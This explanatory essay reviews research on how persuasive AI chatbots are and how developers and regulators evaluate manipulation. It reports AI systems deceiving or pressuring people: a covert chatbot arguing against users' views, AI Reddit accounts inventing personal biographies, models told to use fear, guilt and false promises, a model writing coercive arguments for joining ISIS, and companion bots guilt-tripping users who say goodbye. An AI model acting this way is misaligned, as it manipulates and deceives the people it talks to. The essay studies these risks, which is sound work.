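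The canvassers were also used to speaking to people, but here they had to type, against a model that can write several paragraphs almost instantly. The experiment shows that AI is better at raising small sums by text chat, which charities can use, but it doesn't show that a chatbot would raise more than the same people canvassing door to door.

Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to use one strategy, which was to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve. They did not instruct it to tell moving stories. They chose this "impact" strategy because it had worked in the petition experiments, where it ranked among the middle four strategies.

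Emotion may still have played a part. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms, including emotional activation, although its instructions mentioned only impact. A fact about what a small donation does for a sick child can be moving even in plain prose. But participants also found the AI more empathetic, enjoyable and informative. People who liked a conversation may have given it high marks for everything, so these ratings can't show that feelings caused the donations. The largest gaps were in helping people plan to give, building their commitment and explaining the impact of a donation.

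The result is also relevant to the Rokia experiment, in which only Rokia's letter explained how a donation would help. That explanation may account for some of her appeal's advantage, but the Save the Children experiment can't confirm this because every AI conversation used the impact strategy.

In September 2026, about four and a half months after most of these conversations, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. The conversation with the AI no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. But a charity that asks for donations at the end of the chat would already have the money. Petition organisers could email further requests to the people who signed, because signers had also agreed to receive emails.

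## Sharing, exposure and the effect on a whole population

Experiments on opinions, petitions and donations measure how a message affects people who have seen it. An emotional video might persuade each viewer no more than a plain one and still have a larger effect across a country, because more people share it.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, measured willingness to share and three other outcomes. Between July 2022 and July 2023, they randomly gave 59,440 people one of 11 short climate messages or exercises, or an unrelated passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change, meant to arouse negative emotion.

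| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message | Most effective of the 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | between about 0 and 2.3 points | Making climate change feel close (+2.3) |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | between about 0 and 2.6 points | Writing a letter to a member of a future generation (+2.6) |
| Willingness to share a climate post | +12.1 points (9.8 to 14.6) | The gloomy message |
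| Pages of a tree-planting task completed (0–8) | fewer than the control group | None did better than the control group |

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by the widest margin, but everyone was asked about sharing the same separate post, which said that giving up meat and dairy for two meals a day could cut food-related carbon emissions by 60%. The experiment therefore shows that alarmed people are more willing to pass on a practical tip, not that alarming posts spread further. It also measured only what people said they would do. Nearly all of the other interventions increased willingness to share too, so some of the 12 points may come from thinking about the climate at all.

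The tree-planting task took effort, because participants had to search pages of numbers for particular combinations. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed. People who had read the gloomy message completed fewer pages. This may be partly because they ran out of patience, since the interventions that reduced tree planting were also the longest. When the researchers adjusted for time, five interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but the gloomy message was not among them. The researchers suggest that dwelling on disaster may make planting a few trees seem futile.

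The message also seems to have reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was initially low to moderate. This finding is less certain, because the researchers had to estimate initial belief with a statistical model and there were relatively few doubters (average belief was about 86 out of 100).

The gloomy message did not increase tree planting, but a campaign that tracked only sharing would have chosen it as the best of the 11. In every group, people who were willing to share planted more trees, so the campaign might also have wrongly concluded that a message that increased sharing would increase planting.

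### Moral and emotional words

Evidence about real posts comes mostly from Twitter (now X). In 2017, the psychologist William Brady and colleagues counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "greed", in tweets about contentious topics. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarises their main finding, that each such word was associated with about 20% more retweets. If the increases multiply, a tweet with three of these words would get about 1.7 times as many retweets as one with none (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2).

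Their explanation is that people share such posts to show which side they are on, that the words attract attention, and that likes and ranking algorithms amplify both tendencies.

Later work has made the 20% figure look doubtful. In 2021, Burton, Cruz and Hahn analyzed several collections of tweets and found that counting moral-emotional words predicted retweets no better than a deliberately absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z. Brady and Van Bavel replied with a preregistered replication and a meta-analysis, which found a positive but smaller average effect. All this evidence is correlational. People who use moral-emotional words may also have more partisan followers, who would have retweeted them anyway.

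Sharing is also a poor sign of persuasion. In Leach's study of Change.org petitions, outrage was associated with more reposts but, after controlling for sharing, with fewer signatures. People can also become more inclined to believe a claim without becoming much more inclined to spread it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models argue for or against conspiracy theories in conversations with 3,996 Americans. The models could raise belief as well as lower it. But when participants then wrote mock social media posts, the conversations promoting a conspiracy had little effect on what they wrote, while the debunking conversations had a large effect.

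### How much a little more sharing adds

Even a small increase in sharing could matter if each new viewer also shares. As long as each viewer brings in fewer than one new viewer on average, the total is:

total audience = first audience ÷ (1 − new viewers each viewer brings in)

Suppose (with invented numbers) that 100,000 people see a clip first and that every viewer, including the new ones, brings in 0.5 more on average. The total audience is 200,000. If a more emotional version raises sharing by 20%, each viewer brings in 0.6 and the total becomes 250,000. But if each viewer of the plain clip already brought in 0.8, close to the point of going viral, the same 20% increase raises that figure to 0.96 and the total from 500,000 to 2.5 million.

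So extra sharing usually adds a modest number of viewers and occasionally a very large number. The formula leaves out the platform's own recommendations, and a real clip eventually runs out of new viewers.

### Exposure varies more than persuasiveness

Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have concentrated on how persuasive messages are when they should have concentrated on how many people see them. The most widely seen posts can have audiences tens or even hundreds of times larger than a typical post's, while the best messages are rarely that many times more persuasive than an average one. An average message with a huge audience will therefore usually have more effect than a very persuasive one with a typical audience.

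The experiments on vivid content fit this well. Showing a political ad as video instead of a transcript roughly doubled its effect. A chatbot given the best instruction was only about one and a half times as persuasive as one given the worst.

Tappin's argument doesn't establish that emotional content matters mainly because more people see it. Audiences differ in size for many reasons, including how many followers an account has, how much a campaign spends and what an algorithm recommends. A 12% or 20% increase in sharing is tiny compared with a hundredfold difference in audience. Unless a clip is close to going viral, doubling its effect on each viewer would increase its total effect more than that extra sharing would. Emotion may influence reach more than word counts can detect, but the evidence here doesn't show that it explains much of the difference in audience between a hit and an ordinary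 post.

### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

A field experiment with chatbots shows how much the effect of persuasion can shrink when people aren't sitting down to be persuaded. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly gave 3,160 people one of three things for eight weeks:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally
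- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

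That conclusion is reasonable for a campaign or a foreign government that has to attract users to its own chatbot, but it is less reassuring about companies whose chatbots people already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six major chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. A shift of 1 percentage point among them would be about 1.2 million people, though spread over many countries.

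The true effect could also be zero, or a few times larger. With three equal groups, the margin of error would be up to about 0.09 standard deviations, and less if the analysis adjusted for people's earlier views. The effect also depends heavily on how often users raised the subject. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and help with spreadsheets gives it few chances to discuss economic policy, so a covert campaign on a subject that people ask about every day might have a larger effect.

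### The cost of getting people to talk

Chen and colleagues tried to recruit people for persuasive conversations outside a survey. They placed ads on Meta's platforms offering $1 to anyone who talked to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (0.88%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

They estimated that chatbots cost between $48 and $74 per additional vote, depending on how they recruited people, compared with $100 for video ads that YouTube viewers can't skip. But they assumed the chatbot would have the full 5-point effect that remained after five weeks in their survey experiment, while the ad would have just 1% of that effect. The 1% was the lowest guess from 12 academics and campaign professionals they asked how much would survive outside an experiment.

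The median guess was 14%. The calculation then becomes:

cost per vote = cost per view ÷ effect per view = $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) = about $7

At that rate the ad would be far cheaper than the chatbot. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million people, which gives 21,000 extra votes at 1% and 294,000 at 14%. Showing the Meta ad to 130 million American adults would lead to about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Chen and colleagues say they chose the 1% figure to be conservative and acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. Their estimates therefore can't show that chatbots are cheaper.

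### One clip and one conversation

The same approach works for comparing a widely shared clip with a long conversation:

average shift = share of people who pay attention × effect on each of them

Multiplying this by the number of people reached gives the total effect. In the table, a clip and an invitation to chat each reach 20 million people.

| | Clip | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 20 million (assumed) | 20 million (assumed) |
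| Share who pay attention | 14% (median expert guess for YouTube ads) | 0.88% (Chen and colleagues' Meta ad) |
| Effect on each, on a 0–100 scale | 4 points (a professional political ad) | 10.6 points (Hackenburg and colleagues' information instruction) |
| People affected | 2.8 million | 177,000 |
| Average shift across all 20 million | 0.56 points | 0.09 points |

Although the conversation has more than twice the clip's effect on each person, the clip has about six times the conversation's effect on the population. The 14% is a guess about how much of an ad's effect survives, but the table's figures are calculated as if 14% of people watched properly and the rest learned nothing.

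The share of people reached who pay attention matters most. The experts' guesses ran from 1% to 60%, which would put the clip's average shift between 0.04 and 2.4 points. The clip has the larger effect only if that share is above about 2.3%, and people can scroll past a shared clip, unlike an unskippable ad.

A more persuasive chatbot would raise the average shift only in proportion to the effect of each conversation. In the 2025 framework, chatbots and campaign ads were about equally persuasive, but Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models were more persuasive than the ads. If a new model doubled the effect of a conversation to 21 points, the average shift would rise to about 0.19 points, a third of the clip's. Raising the share of people who accept the invitation from 0.88% to 6% would increase the average shift more.

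The result is also a gross effect. It doesn't account for the fact that some of those 20 million people would otherwise have watched another campaign's clip, or that rivals can release clips of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that working out the net effect on society requires knowing how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion.

### Why the effects seem to be missing

Tadepalli thinks these limits explain why AI persuasion is so hard to find outside studies. People in experiments have agreed to take part and pay attention, and he calls persuading them "easy-mode persuasion". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that persuading people is easy compared with getting their attention.

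Tadepalli draws his evidence from the 2026 midterms and from covert influence operations. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet Democrats beat their polls in key races by about four points, whereas a late swing caused by the ads would have favored Republicans. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from only 1.7% of them. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

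The polling argument is weak. Polls can miss by four points for many reasons, and an AI-generated ad may have replaced one that a film crew would have made. The response rate is better evidence. If every one of the 1.7% of texted voters who replied had been as easy to persuade as people in the most successful chatbot experiments, where support rose by about 20 percentage points, the campaign would have gained about a third of a point (0.017 × 20) among the voters it texted.

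An effect that small would be almost impossible to see in an election result, which is the first reply to Tadepalli. It would also be hard to detect in an experiment. By the standard approximation, finding an effect of 0.034 standard deviations takes about 13,600 people per group, more than four times as many as the whole eight-week experiment had. Baum and colleagues similarly say that testing the effect of repeated doses of partisan media would take an unrealistic number of respondents. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence against a dramatic shift in opinion, but poor evidence against a shift of a point or less.

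Another reply is that campaigns have only just started using chatbots. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns experimenting with chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations a day. One is the campaign of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". Campaigns may get more voters to answer as they gain experience, though voters may also learn to ignore the texts.

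Experiments may also understate what AI can do without ethical limits. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) discusses a covert study in which Zurich researchers posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users. The AI also invented vivid biographies, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The study shows that AI can persuade people outside a survey, but the forum's users were asking for arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention. Linch still gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments.

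The most serious reply is that an AI in charge of a platform could control exposure by manipulating recommendations. Tadepalli mentions this but leaves it out because he is asking whether studies of direct persuasion predict real-world results. If Tappin is right about exposure, manipulating recommendations would have a larger effect than making content more persuasive. A platform could show the same clip to a hundred times more people, and they wouldn't have to agree to a conversation. The effect on each viewer would still limit the total effect. If everyone in a country watched a clip as persuasive as a professional political ad, average opinion would move by about 4 points, unless repeated viewing adds to the effect.

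## How AI threat models and evaluations treat emotional content

Researchers haven't settled how persuasion works, but AI developers and regulators still have to decide which models to hold back, which techniques to forbid and what to test before a release. Some of them class appeals to fear or guilt as manipulation, so it matters whether those appeals influence people more than plain argument does.

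### Emotion as a form of manipulation

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) set out the account of persuasion on which Google later based its threat model. They distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken a person's ability to decide for themselves. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach might cite proven health benefits and shame the client's body in the same conversation.

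They also distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm is the bad result of being persuaded, such as losing money. Process harm is damage to a person's autonomy, which manipulation causes even if nothing bad follows. Rational persuasion causes no process harm on this account, though it can still end badly. For example, someone might be persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to it.

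The researchers then rank six groups of techniques by their risk of process harm, with deception and "manipulative strategies" at the top and personalisation at the bottom. They count stirring up negative emotions as a manipulative strategy, alongside threats and gaslighting. Their main example is fearmongering, which means exaggerating or inventing dangers. They mention vividness only in passing, citing research in which guilt appeals with pictures had longer-lasting persuasive effects than those in text alone.

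This ranking measures how little a technique respects people's judgement. That is a reasonable ethical concern, but readers can easily mistake it for a ranking of how well the techniques work. El-Sayed and colleagues note that emotions differ in their effects, since guilt can make people agree while anger can make them argue back. They also accept that feelings can be part of good reasoning. A tenant who learns that the boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide ought to be frightened. To call a message fearmongering, a tester has to know how large the danger really is, which can't be judged from the emotional wording alone.

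### What the rules cover

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company handles models that might contribute to severe harm. It classifies harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Google calls its threshold for this risk exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", as quoted in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

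Emotion plays no part in that definition. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says the framework covers outcome harms, not process harms. A chatbot that changed people's beliefs and behavior using only statistics could cross the threshold, but making people cry without changing either would not be enough. That is a sensible choice, given how well factual chatbots did in the large experiments on political persuasion.

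Google DeepMind (2026) also describes the threshold as tracking models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "in direct human-AI interactions". On that description, it would not cover someone using a model to make thousands of videos of weeping soldiers, because the viewers never interact with the model.

European law also focuses on outcomes. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, which would have banned "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only if they impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and caused or were likely to cause significant harm. The final Act, which became law in 2024, kept the significant-harm requirement. The ban has applied since February 2025 and does not prohibit emotional appeals as such.

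Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, point out that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They see this as a gap because harms that are minor for each person may add up to a large harm for society. A campaign that moved a million voters by one point on a 100-point scale might matter in a close election, even though it would be hard to name one voter it had significantly harmed.

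OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track in every leading model. It defined the risk by whether a model's output convinced people to change their beliefs or to act, so it did not single out emotion. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion from the list. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

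### What developers have tested

Some early tests of persuasion involved no people. El-Sayed and colleagues describe OpenAI's "MakeMeSay", a game in which one model has to trick another model, which plays a human, into saying a secret word. Other tests count attempts at persuasion. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* introduced a test of whether a model, when asked, will try to talk someone into a harmful belief or an illegal act. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, reports how newer models compare.

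Developers have also run experiments with human participants. Anthropic published one in 2024 in which people read short arguments written by Claude models or humans. OpenAI tested GPT-4o the same year, and Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

| Test | Medium | Is emotion a separate technique? | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
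|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Short written arguments | No, one of four prompts mixed it with logic and credibility | Agreement, straight after reading | Arguments by people | The best model did about as well as people |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Text and voice | No | Political opinions | Material from people | "Medium" risk for text, by a small margin, and "low" for voice |
| *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* | Text | No | Whether the model tries | Other models | Many models complied |
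| Akbulut and colleagues | Text chat | Yes, fear and guilt are two of eight "cues" | Beliefs, petitions and money, straight after the chat | One-sided information cards | The AI beat the cards on most measures for policy and finance, with mixed results for health |

Akbulut and colleagues' study is the most useful of these for judging emotional appeals. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. They then either turned over cards with arguments for one side or chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. In one version of the chat, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In the other, they told it to pursue the goal with eight manipulative cues. The cues included appealing to fear and guilt, turning people against an outside group, making false promises and creating false urgency.

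Afterwards, participants could agree to sign a petition or give up some of their bonus, which was $3 in the American policy study. They learned only at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious. The percentages below come from the researchers' published counts.

| What participants did | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
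| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Gave bonus money to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the other investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked bonus money on their investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Paid for a trial of the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

(The rows on switching count only people who started out on the other side.)

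In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. The most common cues were fear, hostility to outsiders and guilt. People changed their minds about as often in both conditions. The gap between the two rates, 46% and 49%, has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the result is consistent with a modest benefit from the instructions but not a dramatic one.

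People were also less likely to adopt the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. A model may turn to fear because the person is already resisting, and the researchers did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so the result does not show that these appeals backfire. But it also does not support the idea that frightening people is an especially effective way for a chatbot to persuade them.

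The supplements are the exception. The model told to manipulate got 55% of people to switch, 14 points more than the model told not to deceive. Emotional pressure might explain the gap, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. Participants also rated the model told not to deceive as less knowledgeable (2.8 out of 5, against 3.3) and more repetitive, so the manipulative model may have persuaded more people partly because its conversation was better.

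Even the count of cues is uncertain. The language model that counted them was about 95% accurate on clear examples, but only 57% accurate on a harder set of replies that an earlier version had flagged. Experts who labelled a small sample barely agreed with the model's labels (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and agreed even less with those of ordinary people. A limit on how often a model appeals to guilt would be difficult to enforce if experts, laypeople and software identify such appeals so differently.

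Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more persuasive than Google's earlier models. It also concluded that the model did not reach the level that would prompt a closer look. Comparing it with earlier models can show whether the risk is growing, but not how large the risk already was. Google still tests for manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it that includes testing by outsiders.

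### What chatbots do without being asked

In all of these experiments, the model was told to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) instead studied everyday requests for information and advice. The researchers wrote opening questions based on 40 popular posts from four Reddit forums, which covered marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult topics. They then simulated 6,000 conversations with five models and used one of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the persuasive techniques in a large sample of the replies.

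Models appealed to logic in 68.9% of their replies. Framing, or presenting information to favour a particular conclusion, came second at 34.3%, and evidence such as statistics was also among the six most common techniques. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, the share of replies that appealed to logic rose to 77.4%, and the share that encouraged people to reflect for themselves fell to 3.7%.

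Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies in mental-health conversations, compared with 19.6% overall. Affirmation, compliments and appeals to positive emotion were also more common in these conversations. Among the models, Alibaba's Qwen3 used positive emotion most, while Claude Sonnet 4 used the most logic and evidence.

Reddit users answering the same posts appealed to logic in only 22.6% of their comments. They used negative emotion about 10 percentage points more often than the models did, and also drew more on the experience of non-experts. So people may find less emotional pressure in a chatbot's answer than on a forum, at least on these topics. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Poungpeth and colleagues took only the ten comments with the most votes under each post, and emotional comments may attract votes.

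The audit doesn't show how much anyone was persuaded. Language models wrote both sides of the conversations, and the researchers warn that a technique's presence doesn't make a message persuasive. They found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, which suggests that their definition covers nearly any helpful answer. An explanation of why the sky is blue, for example, would probably count as an appeal to logic. The audit does show that the models used the most emotional language when replying to requests for personal support, whereas most of the tests in the table were about politics.

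### The case that tests overstate the danger

Tests that count emotional cues can make a model look dangerous without evidence that it influences anyone. In one example from *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced "empathic and coercive arguments" for joining the terrorist group ISIS. That is a serious safeguard failure that a developer should fix, whether or not the arguments would work. But it only shows what the model can produce. Treating it as evidence about recruitment repeats the mistake of the students who rated colourful messages as persuasive even though their own opinions did not change.

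Realism can mislead in the same way. A test that measures only whether viewers can spot a deepfake would overstate its political influence on them, though the results may be useful for preventing fraud.

The experiments also hold people's attention in ways that real life doesn't. Akbulut and colleagues paid their participants, required at least five exchanges and barred them from leaving the browser window to stop them from looking up the fictitious charities. Someone at home can close the chat or check a claim. In the eight-week experiment, the covert chatbot had little effect on people who were using it for other things.

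A little suspicion may also weaken the effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that chatbots may be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48% (95% interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

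Most experiments on AI persuasion give no such warning, so they may overstate the effect on a public that has learned to be wary. But people running a covert campaign won't warn their targets either. In experiments that include a warning, participants read it minutes before the conversation, and it probably has less effect on someone who read it a month ago.

### The case that tests understate it

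Critics on the other side can point out that none of this covers the situations in which emotion might do the most harm. Akbulut and colleagues say they tested only text, left out AI-generated material for influence campaigns, and did not study companionship, romance or mental health. Most of the other tests also use only text, and they measure opinions immediately after exposure.

These omissions may not matter much for political opinions. Video was only about a tenth of a standard deviation more persuasive than text, and chatbots' effects shrink over the following weeks, so testing immediately tends to overstate the lasting effect. Akbulut and colleagues also measured actions as well as attitudes, which answers one of the older complaints. The objection to these omissions is much stronger for fraud.

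In a family emergency scam, the caller pretends to be a relative who has had an accident or been jailed and needs money at once. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission received more than 5,100 reports of phone scams by people posing as friends or relatives, with losses of over $11 million, or roughly $2,150 per report. Most of these callers probably used no AI, since cheap voice cloning became widely available only around the start of 2023, so the story can work even without the right voice. In March 2023 the Commission warned that scammers were now cloning relatives' voices from short clips found online.

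In scams that use a cloned voice to impersonate a sobbing grandchild, it's hard to say how much of the harm comes from emotion. The voice convinces the victim that the caller is their grandchild, and the sobbing creates urgency that stops them from hanging up and ringing the grandchild's own number. The crying may also hide flaws in the cloned voice.

An evaluation that measures average persuasion would probably miss this risk. Suppose that one call in 1,000 succeeds and costs the victim $2,150. The scammer then makes about $2 per call, which is enough to profit if software makes the calls. A test with 1,000 participants would find one victim on average, and would have a 37% chance of finding none. The average effect would be 0.1 percentage points, far too small to be statistically significant. Testers would need to estimate how often calls succeed and how much each victim loses.

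Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, came closer to testing fraud. They adapted another of OpenAI's games, "MakeMePay", in which a chatbot tries to get money out of someone without offering a good cause. Other participants talked to a chatbot raising money for Save the Children or to one that recommended hotels. The odds that someone would pay were about 85% lower with the chatbot that offered no cause than with the charity chatbot. Across the three scenarios, a tutorial on how language models learn lowered the odds of persuasion by 42%.

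This result offers limited reassurance because the 274 participants knew they were talking to AI. The money was presumably imaginary, since those who agreed to pay the chatbot without a cause offered $43 to $61 on average, which is a lot for people earning $12 an hour. No participant believed that a relative was in trouble, as victims of the grandchild-in-jail scam do. The experiment can't show how people would respond to a cloned voice that gives a good reason to pay, only that they are reluctant to pay a chatbot without one.

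Companion chatbots raise a different problem, because users return to them and may grow attached. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported in 2025 that, across six popular companion apps, chatbots answered roughly four in ten goodbyes with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye up to 14-fold.

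Few people keep chatting after saying goodbye, so even a 14-fold increase may be only a few messages. The researchers found that curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, kept people talking. Emotional pressure still clearly changed behaviour, and a test of whether users agreed with the chatbot, or even liked it, would not have detected this. The finding provides little evidence about vivid content, because a plain sentence such as "You're leaving already?" can be enough to make someone feel guilty.

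Existing lists of manipulative cues also concentrate on unpleasant feelings. Seven of Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues involve fear, guilt, hostility, doubt or pressure, and the eighth is making false promises. None involves warmth or praise. El-Sayed and colleagues do include flattery and simulated empathy, but they class both as trust-building and give them a lower risk ranking. Poungpeth and colleagues worry that steady encouragement could validate harmful beliefs or make people rely too much on chatbots for support. Their audit can't show whether that happens. Testing it would require following real users for months, not just scoring individual replies.

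### An experiment that would separate vividness from information

None of these evaluations can show whether emotional content persuades people because it is vivid or because it contains new information. Orchinik and Rand came closest in the first of their two studies, which randomly assigned the chatbot to use either facts or emotional appeals when discussing housing policy. But they designed the study to test the warning, and the two versions of the chatbot could make different points. The main outcome also averaged four attitude questions with a choice between two charities, which would hide any difference between the effects on opinion and on action.

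A better experiment would vary vividness and information separately. For each of about 20 policy issues with a real petition, researchers would write four messages of equal length:

| | Four facts | Twelve facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain** | Neutral wording | Neutral wording |
| **Vivid** | The same four facts, told through concrete and emotional scenes | The same twelve facts, told the same way |

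The hardest part is making sure the vivid version adds no information. Before the experiment, a separate group would read each message and answer questions about what it implied, such as how many tenants the faulty boilers had poisoned and whether the damage was permanent. The researchers would rewrite any pair that led to different answers. They would also check that readers found the vivid version much more vivid, which many early laboratory experimenters failed to do.

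Half the participants would read their message, and the other half would watch an actor deliver the same words, calmly or with visible distress. Within each half, some people would have to stay to the end and others could skip ahead, as they can on a phone. A control group would get a message about something unrelated.

Participants would then rate their support for the policy from 0 to 100, decide whether to sign the petition with their name and email address, and choose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the organisation behind it. A month later, the researchers would ask about the policy again, test what people remembered and offer them another £1.

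The study would need roughly 4,900 people across the plain and vivid messages to detect an advantage of 0.08 standard deviations, about what video had over text for political ads. The same people could also be used to compare four facts with twelve, because each person would get a message that is either plain or vivid and has either four or twelve facts. If 70% returned after a month, the researchers would need to start with 7,000, plus the control group. They would need about four times as many people to test whether vividness helps more when people can skip the message than when they can't, if that difference were also 0.08.

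If the vivid messages were more persuasive immediately, even though readers had learned the same things from both kinds, vividness itself would be persuasive. If they were more persuasive only after a month, memory would be the likelier explanation. If they produced more signatures and donations but no more support, that would suggest vivid content works mainly by getting existing supporters to act. If twelve plain facts did better than four vivid ones on every outcome, developers would have good reason to worry more about chatbots using statistics than about them telling stories.

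The experiment would not settle the question for fraud, because few ethics boards would let researchers phone people with an imitation of their grandchild sobbing. To answer it, investigators would have to record in each real case whether the caller had cloned a voice, what story they told and how much the victim lost.
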